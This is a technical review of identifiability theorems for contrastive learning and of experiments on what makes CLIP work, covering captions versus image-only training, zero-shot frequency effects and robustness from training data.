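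$$\frac{f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)}{\tau}=\kappa\,z\cdot\tilde z+\text{constant}$$

Comparing a photograph with itself shows that the constant is zero if the temperature matches the data ($1/\tau=\kappa$). The embeddings then have the same dot products as the true directions. Only rotations and reflections of a sphere preserve all dot products, so the encoder recovers the direction up to one of these. The theorem requires infinitely many negatives, an invertible generator and a sufficiently flexible encoder.

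A second version covers factors that fill a box or another convex region. It assumes that the probability of a pair falls off exponentially with the distance between its factors, and its loss uses the same distance in place of the dot product. Minimizing this loss recovers the factors up to an affine transformation (a linear one plus a shift).

Some distances allow each factor to be recovered separately. Rotating the point (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which has the same Euclidean distance from the origin, but the sum of the absolute coordinates rises from 1 to about 1.41. If the loss and the data both use that sum as their distance, a rotated embedding no longer fits, and the recovered factors can differ from the true ones only in order, sign and scale.

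In simulations, a random neural network generated observations from ten factors. When the assumptions held, a linear function of the embedding explained 99.4% of the variance in the factors, compared with 67% for the raw observations and 99.7% for an encoder trained on the true factor values. When the distributions violated the assumptions, the embedding still explained more than 98%. This fell sharply only when the factors varied less across the data set than within pairs, which made true pairs hard to distinguish from mismatched ones.

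Recovering each factor separately depended more on the assumptions. The average correlation between each factor and its matching coordinate was at least 98.6% when the assumptions held, but fell to between 44% and 60% when the embedding space had no boundaries and either the data or the loss used a bell curve. A bell curve looks the same after rotation, so it doesn't determine which axes correspond to the individual factors.

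### When factors vary unequally

Real pairs rarely change all their factors equally. Two crops of a photograph can show very different positions but almost the same colours. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, give each factor its own degree of stability, $\Lambda_i$:

$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\ \propto\ \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \Lambda_i(\tilde z_i-z_i)^2\Bigr)$$

A large $\Lambda_i$ means that factor $i$ hardly changes within a pair, so the ideal score penalizes a difference in that factor more than the same difference in a more variable one. Embeddings of length 1 with an ordinary dot product can't produce these unequal penalties if they have only as many dimensions as there are factors. Stretching the coordinates of the stable factors would give the right penalties, but the embeddings would no longer have length 1.

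In a simulation with five stable and five variable factors, a regression on the InfoNCE embedding explained almost none of the variance in the variable factors ($R^2$ near 0). AnInfoNCE, which addresses this by learning a weight for each coordinate, recovered both groups. Rusak and colleagues prove that only equally stable factors can remain mixed at the minimum of the AnInfoNCE loss. Differences in stability therefore help to separate factors if the loss can represent those differences.

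On real photographs, AnInfoNCE improved the recovery of factors but lowered classification accuracy. Recovery was measured by how accurately a linear probe could tell which alterations, such as a change of brightness, had been applied to an image (50% is chance). The probe's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.4% to 79.3% on ImageNet. Classification accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.2% to 59.0% on ImageNet.

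Rusak and colleagues trace the trade-off mainly to the alterations, which don't produce the bell-shaped variation that the theorem assumes. On rendered scenes, the trade-off disappeared when they changed the true factors directly instead of altering the finished images. Both InfoNCE and AnInfoNCE then classified every object correctly. A nonlinear regression on the embeddings explained 24% of the variance in the factors for InfoNCE and 94% for AnInfoNCE.

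### When some factors never vary

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, start from a sharper division, in which only the style factors ever change within a pair. The factors may depend on one another, and the proof doesn't need to know their distribution. In exchange, it promises recovery only by block.

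The guarantee should weaken when the shared factors never vary within a pair. In Zimmermann's setting, small changes within pairs show which values are near each other, and the embedding preserves those distances. If both members of a pair always have the same position, for example, the pairs show only that the two positions are equal, so any invertible recoding of position would fit them equally well.

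The proof replaces InfoNCE with the alignment-entropy objective. For an encoder $f$ with outputs between 0 and 1 in each of $n$ dimensions, this is

$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|^2-H(f(x))$$

The first term, alignment, is small when the members of a pair have similar embeddings. The entropy $H$ measures how widely the embeddings spread over the space, and reaches its maximum of zero when they fill the unit cube evenly. The two terms are motivated by InfoNCE, whose numerator pulls pairs together while its denominator pushes embeddings apart.

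Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem with InfoNCE on five shared and five style factors. The embedding predicted the shared factors with an $R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00. Even linear regression reached 0.98 in the hardest case, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The second test used rendered objects of seven kinds. When the two members of a pair were small crops of one image, the encoder captured the background colour perfectly but identified the kind of object only 14% of the time, which is chance. When the same crops also had randomly distorted colours, accuracy rose to 100%. A small crop can miss the object, so its kind isn't strictly shared, but the crops still contained enough information to identify it, which the first encoder had failed to use.

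### The theorem for two different kinds of data

Two crops of a photograph come from the same generator, but a photograph and a caption do not. Daunhawer and colleagues extended the block result to this case in 2023, and added private factors. In symbols, their model is

$$x=G_x(c,s,m_x),\qquad t=G_t(c,\tilde s,m_t)$$

where $c$ is the block of $n$ shared factors, $s$ and $\tilde s$ are the two versions of the style factors, and $m_x$ and $m_t$ are the private factors. The theorem assumes that:

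- all factors are continuous, with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere;
- $G_x$ and $G_t$ are smooth and invertible, with smooth inverses, so each observation determines all the factors behind it;
- the shared factors are identical in both members of a pair, and the private factors are independent of everything else;
- every style factor has a positive probability of changing, and a changed value can land anywhere in some neighbourhood of the old one, with a smooth density.

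Let $f$ and $g$ be smooth encoders with exactly $n$ outputs between 0 and 1, and suppose that they minimize

$$L(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-g(t)\|-\tfrac12\bigl(H(f(x))+H(g(t))\bigr)$$

By the theorem, $f(x)=h_x(c)$ and $g(t)=h_t(c)$ for some invertible functions $h_x$ and $h_t$. Each embedding therefore contains all the shared factors and no information about style or private factors beyond what the shared factors imply.

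The proof first shows that the loss can reach zero. Since both generators are invertible, an encoder can compute $c$ exactly. It can then turn the shared factors into percentiles one after another, as in the example of brightness and greenness. The results fill the unit cube evenly, so both entropies are zero, which is their maximum. The photograph and caption have the same $c$, so they get the same embedding and the alignment term is zero too. Any other minimizer must also align every pair and fill the cube evenly.

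Alignment then prevents the embeddings from depending on anything except $c$. If the photograph's embedding depended on sensor noise, changing the noise would move that embedding but not the caption's, so the two would differ in a positive share of pairs. The same would happen if the embeddings depended on a style factor, because its value sometimes changes in only one member of a pair.

The entropy term keeps the encoders from also discarding $c$. Two encoders that always output the same point would be perfectly aligned, but their entropy would be minus infinity. The last step of the proof shows that a smooth function of $c$ must be invertible if its outputs are uniformly distributed over the whole cube.

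### What the experiments recovered

Daunhawer and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with five factors of each type. They generated the observations with two random networks and trained encoders with five outputs to minimize the symmetric InfoNCE loss. The table gives the $R^2$ of nonlinear regressions that predict the true factors from the embeddings. The last column comes from a second test, explained below.

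| Dependence between factors | Shared | Style | Private | Style, after shuffling shared factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Within each group | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Shared factors influence style | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

Here each style factor changed in 75% of pairs. When every style factor changed in every pair and there was no dependence, $R^2$ was 0.99 for the shared factors and 0.00 for the others.

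A high $R^2$ for style doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem. If herons tend to be grey, an embedding that contains only the species still helps predict the colour. The second test removed this connection by shuffling the shared factors between scenes before generating new observations. Where shared factors influenced style, the $R^2$ for style fell from 0.87 to 0.03, so almost all of the earlier $R^2$ had come from the shared factors.

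The second row departs from the theorem. In that simulation the shared factors were correlated with each other but independent of style, so they couldn't have predicted style, and the encoders had stored it directly. Daunhawer and colleagues explain that correlation lowers the effective number of shared factors, which leaves room in the embedding for style. But the theorem allows such correlations. At the minimum of the alignment-entropy objective, the encoder would stretch even a nearly redundant shared factor to fill its dimension. The encoders trained with InfoNCE evidently did not do this.

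The second experiment used Multimodal3DIdent, a set of rendered scenes with generated captions. Each scene contains one of seven objects in one of nine positions. The caption gives the object and its position, which are the shared factors. It also names the object's colour, but the list of colour names it uses is picked at random from three, so colour is a style factor. The object's rotation, the spotlight and the background colour affect only the image, and the choice between five phrasings affects only the caption.

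The embeddings captured object and position well when they had at least three or four dimensions. With more dimensions they also captured colour, partly because the object's horizontal position influenced its colour. They discarded most of the private image information. But the caption's phrasing could still be predicted from the text embedding with 48 to 80% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

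Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, which violates the theorem's first assumption, but their further simulations suggest that the cause is discrete shared factors. When the private factors were discrete and the shared ones continuous, the private factors could be predicted from the embedding no better than chance. When the shared factors were discrete, the embedding also encoded style, and it encoded more when the shared factors had few possible values.

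In Multimodal3DIdent, the shared factors have only 63 combinations (seven objects in nine positions). An encoder that used only these factors would produce 63 separate points, which can't fill a cube, so the first step of the proof fails. If phrasing shifts a caption's embedding slightly, the gaps between these points also let a classifier recognize the shift. If positions were continuous, the same shift would look like a small change in position.

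Another experiment used pairs of images that varied only in continuous factors. When the factors were independent of each other, the encoders recovered the object's position and discarded style and private factors at every embedding size large enough to hold the position.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that the embedding has exactly as many dimensions as there are shared factors. With fewer dimensions, the embedding loses some information about those factors. With more, the outputs of an encoder that uses only the shared factors lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the cube, so their entropy is minus infinity. Encoding some style as well then lowers the alignment-entropy loss, even though it makes the alignment worse. Daunhawer and colleagues tried to estimate the number of shared factors by finding where extra dimensions stop reducing the loss. This gave the correct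 number, five, in the simulation, but only a range of two to four for the image-caption data, where the correct number was three. Nobody knows how many shared factors web photographs and their captions have, or whether CLIP's 512 dimensions are more or fewer than that.

Invertibility is hard to reconcile with captions, because it requires the caption to determine the exact value of every shared factor. "Heron on the left" doesn't give the bird's exact position, and no string of words varies smoothly as the bird moves. Treating "left" as the shared factor doesn't solve the problem, because "left" is discrete and the theorem assumes continuous factors. Strictly, the theorem therefore applies better to pairs of sensors than to photographs and captions. Multimodal3DIdent tests whether its conclusion still holds when the assumptions fail.

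The assumption that shared factors are exactly equal is equally demanding. If captions give a wrong position in one pair out of a thousand, position counts as a style factor, and under the theorem an encoder sized for the remaining shared factors ignores it. With InfoNCE, captions that are right 99.9% of the time still have a high PMI with the photographs they fit, so the best scores make full use of them. Daunhawer and colleagues likewise conclude from their experiments that, without a tight limit on embedding size, contrastive learning can encode any factor that links the two members of a pair.

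### The loss in the proofs is not InfoNCE

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the alignment-entropy objective to study captions that omit or misstate facts. A revision available by October 2026 adds two qualifications to this kind of proof.

The first is that the objective and InfoNCE need not have the same minimizers. With a temperature of 1 and the negative squared distance as the similarity, the InfoNCE loss for a very large batch, minus $\log N$, approaches

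$$\mathbb{E}\|f(x)-g(t)\|^2+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{t'}e^{-\|f(x)-g(t')\|^2}+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\log\mathbb{E}_{x'}e^{-\|f(x')-g(t)\|^2}$$

where $x'$ and $t'$ come from other pairs. The last two terms also reward spreading the embeddings out, but they are not entropies. They measure how crowded the neighbourhood of each embedding is, and the temperature sets the size of the neighbourhood.

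For example, with one shared factor, perfectly aligned encoders and outputs between 0 and 1, the expression is about −0.15 if the embeddings fill the interval evenly and about −0.38 if half of them cluster near 0 and half near 1. Lower is better, so InfoNCE at this temperature favors an encoder that keeps little more than one bit of the factor, while the alignment-entropy objective favors one that keeps all of it. At a temperature of 0.01, InfoNCE instead favors the even spread, for which the expression is about −1.8, compared with −0.69 for the two clusters.

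The approximation is therefore reasonable when the temperature is low relative to the range of the embeddings. It seems to have been good enough in the simulations, where the actual loss recovered the shared factors almost perfectly. Zimmermann's theorem doesn't depend on the approximation, because its proof works with the limit of InfoNCE itself.

### Separate states can share an embedding

The second qualification concerns the last step of the proof. Cai and colleagues show that a smooth function that fills the cube evenly is locally invertible at almost every point but need not be invertible overall. Small changes in the shared factors therefore change the embedding, but two very different states of those factors can have the same embedding.

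This can't happen with a single shared factor, because a function that rose and then fell would have a flat turning point. The embeddings would concentrate there instead of filling the interval evenly.

With two factors there is room to wrap around. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and use them as the radius and angle of a point in a disc:

$$w(u_1,u_2)=\bigl(\sqrt{u_1}\cos(4\pi u_2),\ \sqrt{u_1}\sin(4\pi u_2)\bigr)$$

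As $u_2$ goes from 0 to 1, the point travels around the disc twice. The points still cover the disc evenly, and a second smooth function can reshape the disc into an evenly covered square. But $u_2=0.1$ and $u_2=0.6$ now lead to the same embedding. If both encoders compute this function, every pair is perfectly aligned and both entropies are at their maximum. The loss is therefore zero, even though we can't tell from the embedding whether $u_2$ was in the lower or upper half of its range.

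Cai and colleagues claimed global recovery in an earlier version of their paper, but now claim only local recovery. They note that their proof adapts a strategy from earlier papers, including those of von Kügelgen and Daunhawer. Their example also appears to satisfy the assumptions of both earlier theorems for the alignment-entropy objective, because we can add style and private factors that the encoders ignore. If so, those theorems need either "locally invertible" in place of "invertible" or an extra condition. This does not affect the conclusion that style and private factors drop out.

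One sufficient condition is that the function is locally invertible everywhere and never sends states near the edge of the factor space to the interior of the cube. The double wrapping violates this condition because states with $u_2$ close to 0 or 1 land in the middle of the square.

Zimmermann's result on the sphere still holds, as Cai and colleagues confirm, because its proof doesn't assume even coverage. An encoder that preserves all dot products can't map two different directions to the same output.

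Replacing the idealized objective with InfoNCE would not by itself repair the block theorems. InfoNCE depends only on the joint distribution of the two embeddings in a pair. When the factors are shared exactly, the double wrapping and an encoder that fills the square without merging anything produce the same joint distribution, so they have the same loss at every batch size and temperature.

A little variation within pairs would prevent the merging. If the caption's value of $u_2$ is usually close to the photograph's but rarely equal to it, photographs at 0.1 and 0.6 go with different captions and have different PMI values. Encoders whose scores match the PMI must then represent the two photographs differently. Exact agreement makes the proofs easier but removes the information that distinguishes them.

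The double wrapping would also be visible in experiments. For $k$ turns around the disc, the best prediction of $u_2$ from the embedding has an $R^2$ of $1/k^2$, which is 0.25 for two turns. One such factor among five would pull the average $R^2$ below 0.9. Daunhawer's simulations with independent factors reached 0.99 or more, so the trained encoders had not merged states on that scale. Although the mathematics allows such merging, there is no sign that ordinary training produces it.

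### Coupled factors and more than two views

In all these block theorems, the shared factors must be identical in both members of a pair. Liu and colleagues instead let the photograph and the caption have separate hidden factors, each informative about the other but not equal to it. This extends Zimmermann's approach to different kinds of data. They recover the factors up to a linear transformation, which is stronger than recovery by block, but Cai and colleagues point out that such results need strong assumptions about how the factors are distributed or the shape of the space they occupy.

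Additional kinds of data can divide a block into smaller ones. Suppose that a photograph, a caption and a sound recording all depend on the bird's species, that only the photograph and caption depend on its colour, and that only the photograph and recording depend on its distance. Photographs and captions would then identify species and colour as one block, and photographs and recordings would identify species and distance as another. Species is the only factor in both blocks. In 2023, Yao and colleagues studied this kind of setting, where each of several views reflects only some of the factors. Cai and colleagues list that work among those that use the same entropy-based proof strategy, so the distinction between local and global recovery matters there too.

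## Are captions the reason CLIP works?

CLIP works in three senses. Its image embeddings transfer, meaning a linear probe on them does well on tasks CLIP never trained for. It classifies images zero-shot, using only written class names. It is also robust, in that its accuracy falls less than an ordinary classifier's when the test images change, for example from photographs to sketches.

Controlled experiments only partly support the weak-label argument, which suggests that captions account for all three. Zero-shot classification needs images paired with text, but a large enough network can learn good image features without paired text if it has enough images. Robustness depends mostly on which images are in the training set.

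We can't tell from CLIP's original results whether captions are the reason it works, because CLIP differed from earlier models in its captions, loss, networks and data all at once. The useful experiments hold some of these fixed and vary the others.

### Captions link photographs to one another

CLIP's loss never compares two photographs, but Zhang and colleagues prove that captions provide the comparison indirectly. Suppose we pick a caption at random, then independently pick two photographs that could accompany it. The probability of getting $x$ and $x'$ is

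$$P_T(x,x')=\sum_t p(t)\,p(x\mid t)\,p(x'\mid t)$$

With the spectral loss, training on photographs and captions gives the same best image embeddings, up to rotation and scaling, as training on these pairs of photographs without text.

The proof builds on their factorization of the normalized co-occurrence table $A$. Normalizing $P_T$ in the same way gives $AA^\top$, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of $A$, so both tables have the same patterns among photographs. Only the strengths of the patterns change, because each singular value is squared.

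In the dog and cat example, a photograph of the mostly-dog kind has the caption "dog" with probability 0.55, "cat" with probability 0.15 and "pet" with probability 0.30. If we pick a second photograph with the same caption, it is also of the mostly-dog kind 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a random photograph. SimCLR instead pairs two altered copies of one image. These nearly always show the same animal, but SimCLR never pairs photographs of two different dogs, as a shared caption can.

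Zhang and colleagues' bound on the linear-probe error includes both sides of this trade. Apart from constants and the error from finite data, it is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\sigma_{d+1}^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of pairs whose members belong to different classes, and $\sigma_{d+1}$ is the strength of the strongest co-occurrence pattern that doesn't fit into $d$ dimensions. Accurate captions lower $\alpha$, and captions that connect many different photographs of the same thing lower $\sigma_{d+1}$.

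To compare the two kinds of link on real data, Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP and SimCLR on the same 15 million Flickr images. Using images from ten ImageNet classes, they estimated that 60% of CLIP's implied links joined different classes, compared with 85% for SimCLR. But they calculated these figures from similarities between learned embeddings, so the figures describe the trained encoders more than the training pairs. SimCLR's training pairs were two crops of one photograph, which rarely belong to different classes, so the error rate of those pairs can't be 85%.

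In another of their experiments, SimCLR reached a linear-probe accuracy of 61.2% on ImageNet. Accuracy rose to 67.4% when training also paired each image with its nearest neighbour in the batch, as judged by OpenAI's CLIP. Pairing images by meaning evidently helps, but the experiment doesn't show that language is the reason, because OpenAI's CLIP had already learned from 400 million other images.

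### The same images with and without captions

In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP and SimCLR more carefully, training both on the same images with the same type of image encoder (ResNet-50) and the same random alterations of the images. The main remaining difference was that CLIP paired each image with a caption, while SimCLR paired it with another altered copy of the image. When CLIP was trained with only its usual resizing and cropping, its average accuracy fell by 10%, so a comparison that didn't match the alterations could have hidden the benefit of captions.

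The images came from three collections. COCO has captions by paid annotators, who were told to describe the important parts of the scene. Conceptual Captions (CC) has filtered descriptions from web pages. YFCC has the unfiltered titles that Flickr users gave their own photographs. The table shows average linear-probe accuracy on 12 other data sets. BLIP is a model that captions images.

| Training images | No captions (SimCLR) | One original caption | One BLIP caption | Five captions |
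|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 120,000 | 56.0% | 57.5% | – | 61.3% (human) |
| CC, 100,000 | 55.9% | 53.1% | 53.7% | 57.8% (BLIP) |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5% | 34.7% | 54.8% | 58.8% (BLIP) |
| YFCC, 500,000 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 61.8% | – |

Captions helped on COCO but hurt on the small samples of web data. They hurt most on YFCC, where the titles often add something that the picture doesn't show. Replacing those titles with BLIP's descriptions, while keeping the same images, raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. More data also helped, and the original captions began to improve results at about 50,000 images for COCO, 200,000 for CC and 500,000 for YFCC.

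We should expect roughly this if captions are noisy labels, since noisier labels take more examples to average out. Further experiments separated two kinds of noise by building captions from COCO's lists of the objects in each image. When these captions named every object and always used the same word for it, CLIP reached 59.2%, higher than with one human caption. Leaving out random objects lowered this to 57.7%, and varying the words as well lowered it to 56.6%.

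Using several captions per image reduced the damage. With five incomplete and inconsistent synthetic captions, accuracy recovered to 58.9%. With five human captions it reached 61.3%, so people's descriptions contain useful information that a list of objects lacks.

Paraphrasing the captions also helped. Santurkar and colleagues had GPT-J, a language model that never saw the images, reword each original caption five times. On 200,000 CC images, this raised accuracy from 57.0% to 58.8%. The paraphrases contained no new information about the images, so the gain must have come from making CLIP less sensitive to wording.

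SimCLR, by contrast, hardly improved with more images. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that captions can be worth more than any number of images, but their largest training sets had 2 million images, and later work with larger networks and a different image-only method contradicts them.

### Image-only training at web scale

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 2 billion images. They trained CLIP on the images and captions of MetaCLIP, an open data set built to reproduce CLIP's, and trained image-only models on the same images. Their main image-only method was DINOv2, which uses no negatives. It trains a network to match its output for one crop of an image to the output of a slowly updated copy of itself for another crop. The network also learns to predict the features of hidden patches.

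The image encoders had between 1 and 7 billion parameters. To test them, the researchers froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model (Llama-3 8B), and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. Earlier encoders trained without text had done badly on this test, especially when the question required reading words or charts in the image.

CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while the image-only DINOv2 models kept improving up to 7 billion. From 5 billion onwards, the DINOv2 models had a higher average than CLIP over 16 question-answering benchmarks. They were better at questions about visual detail. CLIP was better on text and charts, but the gap closed when the largest DINOv2 model was trained on 8 billion examples instead of 2 billion. The DINOv2 models also did better than MetaCLIP's own models on ImageNet linear probes, on outlining objects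 and on estimating depth.

When Fan and colleagues trained the 1-, 2- and 3-billion-parameter models on ImageNet instead, the models did worse on every measure and didn't improve with size. Earlier comparisons had usually trained image-only models on smaller collections like this, so part of CLIP's apparent advantage came from its data.

Captions still influenced which images the image-only models trained on, because MetaCLIP selected its images partly by matching captions against a list of concepts. The question-answering test also trains the language model on images and text after the encoder has been trained. But the encoder never received a caption, and its features were as useful as CLIP's. Later in 2025, Meta released DINOv3, another image-only model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 1.7 billion images.

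Captions are therefore one way to get transferable features, and probably the more efficient one for small networks. The idea behind weak labels, that one observation can supervise another, may also apply to image-only training, since two crops of a photograph share causes too. However, the proofs about InfoNCE don't cover DINOv2, because it uses a different loss.

### Does training need contrast?

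An image encoder can also learn from captions without negatives, as part of a model trained to generate each image's caption. In theory this captures the same link between image and caption, because dividing a perfect generator's $p(t\mid x)$ by $p(t)$ gives the density ratio. But the generator also has to learn $p(t)$, including the grammar and common phrases that CLIP can mostly ignore.

Before choosing the contrastive loss for CLIP, Radford et al. (2021) compared three ways to learn from the same captions. Predicting which words a caption contains, in any order, reached a given zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet about three times as efficiently as generating the caption word by word. The contrastive loss was about four times as efficient as predicting the words in any order.

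A later comparison was more favourable to generation. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023), by Michael Tschannen and colleagues at Google, compared captioning with contrastive training using matched data, computing power and network size. The encoders trained to generate captions were competitive with the contrastive ones on image classification and better on tasks that combine images and language.

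The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Radford and colleagues measured how quickly a model learns to classify zero-shot, while the Google team's main finding was about the quality of the image features. Contrastive training helps more with zero-shot classification because it directly trains the model to choose the right text for an image. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result in a theoretical model that assumes conditional independence, where the contrastive loss is effective for zero-shot classification and a squared-error loss is not.

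### What zero-shot classification needs

An encoder trained only on images can't compare a photograph with a sentence, so zero-shot classification requires paired text at some stage. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, measured how much accuracy drops when that text is a real caption instead of a clean label. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images and trained a small CLIP model on these image-text pairs.

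With the Flickr text as captions, the model classified 31.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly. When each caption was just a stock sentence containing the true class name, accuracy was 50.5%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images and labels reached 48.7%. So the contrastive loss did about as well as a standard classifier when the labels were clean, and using the real captions lowered its accuracy by 19 percentage points. For 94% of the images, the class name appeared somewhere in the text, so the surrounding words must have made the names harder to learn from, at least with so few images.

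The image encoder doesn't have to learn from the paired text. In 2022, Zhai and colleagues froze a trained image encoder and trained only a text encoder to match it. Char and colleagues recount that this can give strong zero-shot accuracy. The method, called LiT, still used 4 billion image-caption pairs, according to Fang and colleagues. Captions are therefore essential for attaching names to features, but the features themselves can come from other training.

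CLIP learns common names much better than rare ones. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets appeared in the training data. An image-caption pair counted only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the image. Across ten CLIP models and four training sets, accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency.

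When accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, each equal gain takes more examples than the last. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of herons raised accuracy by 10 points, the next 10 points would take another 90,000. Udandarao and colleagues checked whether frequent concepts did better only because the training data contained near-copies of their test images. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million and retrained the model. Overall accuracy fell, but the relationship between frequency and accuracy remained. It also held for a model trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

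These are mostly correlations, and common concepts could be easier to recognize for other reasons. Still, we should expect this pattern when training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, because rare concepts hardly affect the average loss. The weak-label argument explains what CLIP could learn from unlimited pairs, but what it has learned so far depends largely on how often each concept appears in its training data.

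More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues therefore built a test from 290 of the rarest, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on this test than on ImageNet, although the gap was narrower for larger models.

The same study found that the image and caption shared none of the listed concepts in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M, a large web collection, and in 36% of the YFCC pairs. This may partly explain why YFCC's original titles did so badly in Santurkar and colleagues' experiment.

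### When a larger text encoder hurts

Char and colleagues found that enlarging the text encoder can lower zero-shot accuracy, which is surprising if captions are valuable. With the standard image encoder, the average zero-shot score over 30 tasks was 38.1% for a text encoder with 18 million parameters, 37.7% for the usual one with 63 million, and lower still for one with 145 million.

The largest text encoders fitted the training captions best, and overfitting doesn't fully explain this. When Char and colleagues held out some pairs from the training collection, several of the models with oversized text encoders matched those unseen images and captions better than the models with the best zero-shot scores did. Their learning generalized to new pairs from that collection but not to the test tasks.

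This may be a case of prompt bias, the mismatch between prompts and real captions. A larger text encoder can exploit more of caption writers' habits, such as using stock phrases for certain kinds of picture. These habits help it identify the right caption but are of little use when every prompt has the form "a photo of a heron". Char and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

They found a remedy in weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small during training. In the model with the 145-million-parameter text encoder, doubling weight decay for the text encoder alone raised the score by 2.3 percentage points to 39.3%, higher than any smaller text encoder had achieved with the same image encoder. Doubling it for the image encoder alone lowered the score by 0.7 points. Randomly switching off parts of the text encoder during training (dropout) also helped.

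The training sets had only 3 and 12 million pairs, and Char and colleagues expect the best text encoder to be larger with more and better captions. For the largest image encoder, the largest text encoder was already best on the 12-million-pair set. The result therefore doesn't imply that text encoders in current large models are too big.

### Robustness follows the training images

Models trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected in nearly the same way. CLIP loses about 6. Comparing such losses can be misleading, because models with higher accuracy on the original test usually do better on the new one as well. Fang and colleagues therefore use effective robustness, which compares a model $f$ with what we would expect from its ImageNet accuracy:

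$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\bigr)$$

The function $\beta$ is a curve fitted to models trained on ImageNet. For a given ImageNet accuracy, it estimates such a model's accuracy on the new test.

Fang and colleagues used this measure to test several causes of CLIP's robustness. CLIP trained on the ImageNet images with recovered Flickr text was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same images. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Changing the prompts made no real difference, and contrastive training on ImageNet images without text gave little or no robustness. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the size of CLIP's training set isn't the cause.

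Switching to more varied images did make a difference. CLIP trained on about 15 million YFCC images was more robust than models trained on ImageNet. To find out whether the captions were responsible, Fang and colleagues trained SimCLR on the same images without text, then used the captions very crudely to turn it into a classifier. If a title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, that name became the image's label. Only 11% of the images got a label this way.

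| Training on the YFCC images | ImageNet | Average on changed test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels found by text search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model had no text encoder, yet it was nearly as accurate and about as robust. It used captions literally as weak labels, so it is good evidence that noisy labels are enough for this task. But unlike CLIP, it can recognize only the classes the researchers searched for.

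These models were much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, so the result might not hold for better ones. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. "More varied images" is also a vague explanation, because CLIP's training data might lead it to learn more general features or might just include images like those in the tests.

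In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second possibility with ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. For each drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every image in CLIP's training data that was more similar to the drawing than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Retraining CLIP on the remaining images lowered its accuracy on the drawings only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to get about 14%.

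The deletion left many other drawings in the training data, so CLIP could still learn what drawings look like. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, for example, the deletion removed close matches but kept sketches of cats and chairs. The result is therefore weaker evidence for general features than it first appeared.

The following year, members of the same group removed the whole style (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled thousands of web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous cases, then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the full collection. At least 6.4% of the images left over from the 2023 experiment, more than 11 million, were renditions.

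They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all photographs, and compared it with CLIP trained on a random sample of the same size. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets.

| Training images (57 million) | Tests on photographs | Tests on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

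CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on them, although it was slightly better on photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap. Nobody has repeated the test with the billions of images that current models use, because that would require sorting all of them by style.

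The 2024 result replaces the more optimistic reading of the 2023 result and makes Fang and colleagues' conclusion more specific. CLIP handles drawings well mainly because it trained on drawings. Some knowledge carries over from photographs, since 17.8% is far above chance and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But a few renditions helped more than a much larger number of photographs.

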